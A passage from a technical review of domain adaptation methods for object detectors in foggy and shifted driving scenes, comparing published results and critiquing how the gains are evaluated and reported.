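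Online adaptation brings a small and uneven gain on Watercolor. Accuracy rises from 37.2 to 47.8 for cars and from 21.3 to 30.0 for dogs, but falls for the other four categories.

The online baseline is Tent (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which makes a model's predictions more decisive by adjusting only its normalisation layers. These layers rescale the features and hold less than 1% of the parameters. Wang and colleagues tested Tent on classification, using batches of 64 or 128 images. Large batches matter because the layers estimate the mean and spread of the features from the batch, and because a lone prediction can become perfectly decisive by putting all its probability on whichever class is already ahead. VS and colleagues note that Tent needs large batches, but they run every experiment with a batch size of 1, as their setting requires, so Tent is a weak baseline here.

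A comparison with teacher–student training without the memory, also run online, would be more informative. The results tables include this baseline only offline. In the test of the method's parts, it scores 32.5, supervised contrastive learning scores 33.8 and the full memory scores 37.7. The memory clearly helps offline, but how much it contributes to the 4.6-point online gain is unknown.

In the offline test, the score rises with the size of the memory, from 36.7 with 256 items to 37.1 with 512 and 37.7 with 1,024. But the row for 512 items matches IRG's published fog result exactly in all eight categories. Two different methods are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one of the rows is probably a copying error, which makes the effect of memory size less certain.

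### What the online test leaves out

Each image updates the detector, so the order of the images could affect the result. VS and colleagues repeated the online runs with the images shuffled and found that the scores varied little. Accuracy also rose as the detector processed more images.

Speed is a more practical obstacle, because adapting to one image takes about one second, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres in that time. VS and colleagues name faster adaptation as a goal for future work.

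The way they score the online runs also makes the method look better than it would in use. After the detector has passed through the test images once, they evaluate the final version on the same images. This doesn't leak true labels into adaptation, but the score reflects what the detector learned from the whole set. On the road, only the prediction made at the time matters, yet here a car missed in the tenth image counts as found if the detector can find it after the five-hundredth.

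Each run also has only one target domain. VS and colleagues argue for online adaptation because a deployed detector meets varied conditions, but their tests never move from fog to rain or back to clear weather, and shuffling foggy images doesn't test such changes.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran that kind of test on computer-generated driving scenes in *What, How, and When Should Object Detectors Update in Continually Changing Test Domains?* They did not test MemXformer, but they did test a mean teacher that updates all its parameters. The scenes went from cloudy through overcast, fog, rain, dawn and night to clear daylight, the condition of the original training images. In fog, adaptation raised the score from 19.7 to 26.8. But the updates made the detector worse in clear daylight, where it scored 41.6, compared with 45.6 for the original detector without adaptation. Yoo and colleagues'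 method scored 45.0 on the clear images. It freezes the original parameters, trains only small added modules and skips updates when the images haven't changed much.

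## How well do the reported gains stand up to scrutiny?

Oza and colleagues tabulate the published scores of 34 methods but caution that the comparison is "not necessarily fair". Each team starts from its own version of the baseline detector. For instance, Chen and colleagues resized images to 500 pixels on the shorter side, while a later mean-teacher method used 600 pixels and a different way of extracting the features of each region proposal. Learning rates in the table range from 0.00001 to 0.00625, and training lasts from 10 to 50 passes over the data.

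They instead compare improvements, calculated as the adapted score minus the source-only score from the same paper. If a team trained both models with the same settings, the effect of those settings should mostly cancel out. For example, two methods that adapt from Cityscapes to BDD100K, a large and varied set of American street scenes, score 24.3 and 26.9, yet both improve on their own source-only model by 3.5 points.

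The change of measure moves MeGA-CDA in both directions:

| Source → target | Score | Rank by score | Improvement | Rank by improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes → Foggy Cityscapes | 41.8 | 2nd of 31 | 17.4 | 8th of 31 |
| Sim10K → Cityscapes | 44.8 | 9th of 23 | 10.5 | 10th of 23 |
| KITTI → Cityscapes | 43.0 | 9th of 15 | 12.8 | 4th of 15 |
| Cityscapes → KITTI | 75.5 | 2nd of 7 | 22.0 | 1st of 7 |

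MeGA-CDA falls six places in fog but rises five on KITTI to Cityscapes when methods are ranked by improvement over their source-only models instead of by final score. The method with the highest fog score, 43.5, uses a newer type of detector and drops to 25th by improvement because its source-only model already scored 34.0. The method with the largest improvement in fog, 20.0 points, started from about 20 and reached 40.3, which is below MeGA-CDA's score. Ranking by improvement is therefore also biased, because a weak starting point leaves more room to improve. Oza and colleagues concede that the measure is imperfect and argue only that it is better than comparing raw scores.

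They also find that no family of methods is clearly best. One pseudo-label method outperforms Chen and colleagues' adversarial method on many benchmarks, but several later adversarial methods, including MeGA-CDA, outperform the pseudo-label method. Adversarial training is unstable and needs careful tuning, while self-training is stable but can reinforce its own mistakes. One of the strongest methods in fog, with an improvement of 19.6 points, combines adversarial alignment, image translation and a mean teacher.

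### Fairer source-only models

Comparing an adapted detector with a source-only model measures the gain from adaptation only if both models otherwise get the same training. Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024) found in *Align and Distill* that they usually don't. Adapted detectors often train on heavily altered images, and many average their parameters over time, as a mean teacher does. Neither technique requires target images, so Kay and colleagues argue that the source-only model should use both too.

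With these changes, the source-only detector's score on Foggy Cityscapes rose 7.2 points, from 51.9 to 59.1, even though it had not been trained on foggy images. The oracle gained only 2.6 points from the same changes, so the gap left for adaptation to close shrank by 4.6 points. Earlier papers had credited gains of this kind to adaptation.

Kay and colleagues rebuilt five leading methods in one code base, with the same feature extractor, pretraining and image size. Four of the methods use a mean teacher, and the fifth relies on adversarial alignment alone. The team tested all five on fog, on the shift from Sim10K to Cityscapes, and on a new benchmark of sonar video, in which a detector trained to find salmon in one Alaskan river has to find them in another.

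On Sim10K, the fair source-only model beat all five methods. In fog, some of the five also scored below it, and the best scored 3.9 points below the oracle. None of the five beat a fair oracle on any of the three benchmarks, although earlier papers had reported adapted detectors doing so.

Kay and colleagues' own method, ALDI++, did better. It is a mean teacher with a stronger starting model and no adversarial alignment. It came within 0.4 points of the oracle in fog and was the only method to beat the fair source-only model on Sim10K. That advantage almost disappeared with a larger transformer-based feature extractor, when the source-only model scored 81.7, ALDI++ 81.8 and the oracle 89.8.

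Two of the re-run methods show how easily a published ranking can mislead. Their papers reported fog scores 3.3 points apart, but the teams had tested against different versions of the true labels. With the same labels, the lower-ranked method scored higher. When Kay and colleagues rebuilt both methods with the original type of feature extractor, the order reversed again, and with a modern one the difference was smaller.

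Every result in the field also relies on labelled target images, because researchers check scores on them to choose training settings and which version of the model to keep. Someone adapting a detector without target labels can't do this, so Kay and colleagues treat all the published scores, including their own, as an upper bound.

### What carries over to the group's methods

The five re-run methods did not include MeGA-CDA, IRG or MemXformer, so these results are only indirect evidence about the group's work. What can be inferred from them also differs from method to method.

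MeGA-CDA has no teacher, so weight averaging gave its adapted model no advantage over the source-only model. It matters more how much adversarial alignment adds to a better detector. In MeGA-CDA's own tests, a single global discriminator raised the fog score by about 12 points. Kay and colleagues gained between 2.3 and 3.9 points in fog when they added several versions of adversarial alignment to their plain source-only model. Alignment added at most 2.6 points to the fair source-only model and only 0.2 to self-training. Its effect on the sonar videos ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.1.

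This comparison suggests that much of what alignment did in 2021 was make up for a weak detector, though it doesn't show that MeGA-CDA's gain was spurious. Kay and colleagues began with a much stronger detector, pretrained on a large set of labelled everyday photographs and fed images 1,024 pixels on the shorter side. They also used fog of three densities, while *Foundation Model Priors Enhance Object Focus in Feature Space* (2025) describes tests on the thickest fog only, so scores on "Foggy Cityscapes" don't always refer to the same images.

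The criticism fits IRG and MemXformer more closely, since both rely on heavily altered images and parameter averaging. Their implementation details for the source-only model list the optimiser, the learning rate and ten passes over the data, but mention neither technique. Some of IRG's 11.9-point gain over the source-only model in fog might therefore be possible without any foggy images, though nobody has measured how much.

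Kay and colleagues also ran a test close to the source-free setting. When they removed the source images from self-training, the fog score fell from 64.5 to 59.3. This is well above the plain source-only model's 51.9, but almost identical to the 59.1 that augmentation and averaging achieve before any adaptation. They did not design their method to work without source images, and a method built for that purpose might lose less.

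The group has two reasonable replies. One is that the ablations, which add a method's parts one at a time, compare variants within a single setup. IRG's mean-teacher baseline has the same augmentation and averaging as the full method, so the criticism doesn't apply to the 2.8 points that IRG adds to it in fog. That figure is a better estimate of what the graph and its contrastive loss contribute than the full 11.9 points. Differences this small need repeated runs. Kay and colleagues ran one of their comparisons three times and found standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4 points. Variation of that size would be too small to explain a gain of 2.8 points, but it could explain some differences of half a point.

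In the group's defense, Oza and colleagues had already asked for most of these reforms in 2021. They called for uniform training and testing, trials on detectors other than Faster R-CNN, and datasets in which weather, place, vehicle types and traffic density all change together. They also wanted tests in medical imaging, where a lesion detector may fail on scans from another device. However, the group's next two detection papers kept to Faster R-CNN and the usual benchmarks, and compared raw scores across papers.

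### Comparing the group's own papers

Those raw scores are hard to compare even within the group. MeGA-CDA uses VGG16 as its backbone, the network that extracts features, while IRG and MemXformer use the newer ResNet-50. IRG's lower score in fog therefore reflects a different backbone as well as the absence of source images. The source-only models score similarly, at 24.4 with VGG16 and 25.2 with ResNet-50, but the two backbones may not respond equally well to adaptation.

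The baseline scores vary too. On Sim10K, the mean teacher scores 39.7 in the IRG paper and 42.3 in the MemXformer paper, and on KITTI to Cityscapes it scores 41.2 and 43.6. MemXformer's offline score of 44.2 on Sim10K is therefore 4.5 or 1.9 points better than the mean teacher, depending on which baseline score one uses. In fog, the MemXformer paper gives 34.3 for this baseline in its main results and 32.5 in its test of the method's parts. IRG and the 512-item version of MemXformer also share a row of fog results, which can't count as two separate measurements until someone reruns them.

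Other groups have reused some of these numbers. *Foundation Model Priors Enhance Object Focus in Feature Space* repeats the IRG paper's source-only results for every category, although its own experiments use a different learning rate and batch size. The measure that Oza and colleagues proposed was meant to compare two models trained the same way, and an improvement calculated from those repeated results doesn't do that.

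### Later results

Several groups have since passed these scores by a wide margin, mostly with newer detectors. *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (VCR, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) adapts YOLOv10, a fast detector that predicts boxes without region proposals. Its method, RT-SFOD, fuses pseudo-labels from the detector's two prediction branches and keeps the detector's features varied. CGSA, by Dai and colleagues, adapts a transformer-based detector by dividing an image into object-like regions and aligning them by category. For online adaptation, *FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector built on DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on unlabelled images.

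These are the scores in fog, with a dash where the source-only or oracle figure is not reported:

| Method | Setting | Detector | Source-only | Adapted | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeGA-CDA | With source images | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 24.4 | 41.8 | 43.5 |
| SEEN-DA (2025) | With source images | Faster R-CNN | – | 57.5 | – |
| IRG | Source-free | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 25.2 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
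| FALCON-SFOD | Source-free | Faster R-CNN | – | 46.9 | – |
| VFM-SFOD | Source-free | Deformable DETR | – | 47.1 | – |
| CGSA | Source-free | RT-DETR | – | 53.2 | 56.1 |
| RT-SFOD, large | Source-free | YOLOv10-L | 36.5 | 53.8 | – |
| MemXformer | Online | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 25.2 | 29.8 | 43.1 |
| FogTTA | Online | RF-DETR with DINOv2 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

FALCON-SFOD (the method from *Foundation Model Priors*) and VFM-SFOD both use large pretrained vision models during adaptation. They score about ten points above IRG but below RT-SFOD, which uses a newer detector.

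The detector often matters more than the adaptation. In tests by VCR and colleagues, the large YOLOv10 without adaptation scores 36.5 in fog, almost level with IRG after adaptation. On Sim10K, even the smallest YOLOv10 scores 51.2 unadapted, compared with 45.2 for the adapted IRG detector. Replacing the old detector therefore helps more on that benchmark than adapting it with IRG. Adapting the new one helps further, with RT-SFOD raising the large YOLOv10's score from 56.5 to 71.2.

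Simple methods also account for most of the gain from adaptation itself. With the medium-sized YOLOv10, VCR's starting score in fog was 30.5. Recomputing the normalisation layers' statistics on foggy images raised it to 37.4, and a plain mean teacher raised it to 45.2. VCR's two new components added the last 2.2 points. The mean teacher similarly accounted for 9.1 of IRG's 11.9-point gain.

FogTTA, by Abedi and colleagues, is the most direct successor to MemXformer. It also uses a teacher and a student and processes each image once. Its unadapted detector scores 56.1, the same as the oracle of Dai and colleagues and well above every adapted detector in its comparison. Adaptation adds 1.5 points, with gains in all eight categories. MemXformer added 4.6 points, but the two methods close similar shares of the gap to their oracles, 32% for FogTTA and about 26% for MemXformer. Starting with a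 better detector leaves much less room for online adaptation to improve the score, at least in synthetic fog.

Abedi and colleagues adapt on the 2,975 foggy training images and score on the separate set of 500, which avoids MemXformer's problem of scoring the detector on images it has already adapted to. But they test only on fog. The experiment by Yoo and colleagues is still more informative about changing weather, because it showed that continuous updates can harm the detector once the weather clears.

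Harder shifts leave more room for improvement. CGSA scores 2.9 points below its oracle in fog, 11.3 points below on BDD100K (53.0 against 64.3), and 19.1 points below on KITTI to Cityscapes (60.8 against 79.9).

Adaptation also helps on at least one real shift unrelated to driving. In *ALDI-RAY*, Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025) applied ALDI++ to security X-rays, where differences in scanning devices and conditions change the images in ways that people can hardly notice. Averaged over six transfers between three sets of scans, the source-only model scored 40.2, Chen and colleagues' adversarial method 52.5, and ALDI++ with a VGG16 backbone 56.4. ALDI++ averaged 72.5 with a transformer backbone, but Heidari and colleagues give no source-only score for that backbone. Their only source-only model is a plain Faster R-CNN. Kay and colleagues criticised this practice, so the size of the gain remains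 uncertain here too.

Comparisons between the newer papers need the same caution as those between the older ones, because papers can report different scores for the same method. For example, the source-free method of Liu and colleagues scores 40.3 in fog according to Dai and colleagues, but 35.9 according to VCR.

### Conditions the benchmarks leave out

All these tests assume that the categories to be scored are the same in both domains, which Oza and colleagues identified as unrealistic. A new city may lack some of the source categories or contain vehicles that the detector has never learned. If a category is missing from the target, aligning the two domains as a whole pushes target objects towards a category they can't belong to. Oza and colleagues suggest giving less weight to source examples from missing categories. Unknown objects are harder to handle, because the method must recognise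 them as unknown without labels and then leave them out of the alignment.

Class imbalance is a related problem. Cars vastly outnumber trains on real streets, and the proportions vary between places. The usual correction is to give rare categories more weight in training, but the proportions in the target domain are unknown, so a method would have to estimate them first. BDD100K, the most varied driving target in these comparisons, only partly tests this problem because the standard version uses only daytime images and the published comparisons score seven categories, excluding trains.

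The source data is also simpler than in practice. A company may have labelled images from many cities, some of which resemble the new city far more than others. Oza and colleagues argue that aligning the target with all of these cities at once may work worse than aligning it with only the relevant ones.

Most benchmarks treat each domain as fixed, but light and weather change gradually and sometimes return to what they were. Oza and colleagues want methods that adapt from one or a few images at a time, with little computation and without forgetting earlier conditions. MemXformer can adapt from so few images, but it is still slow, and nobody has tested how much it forgets.
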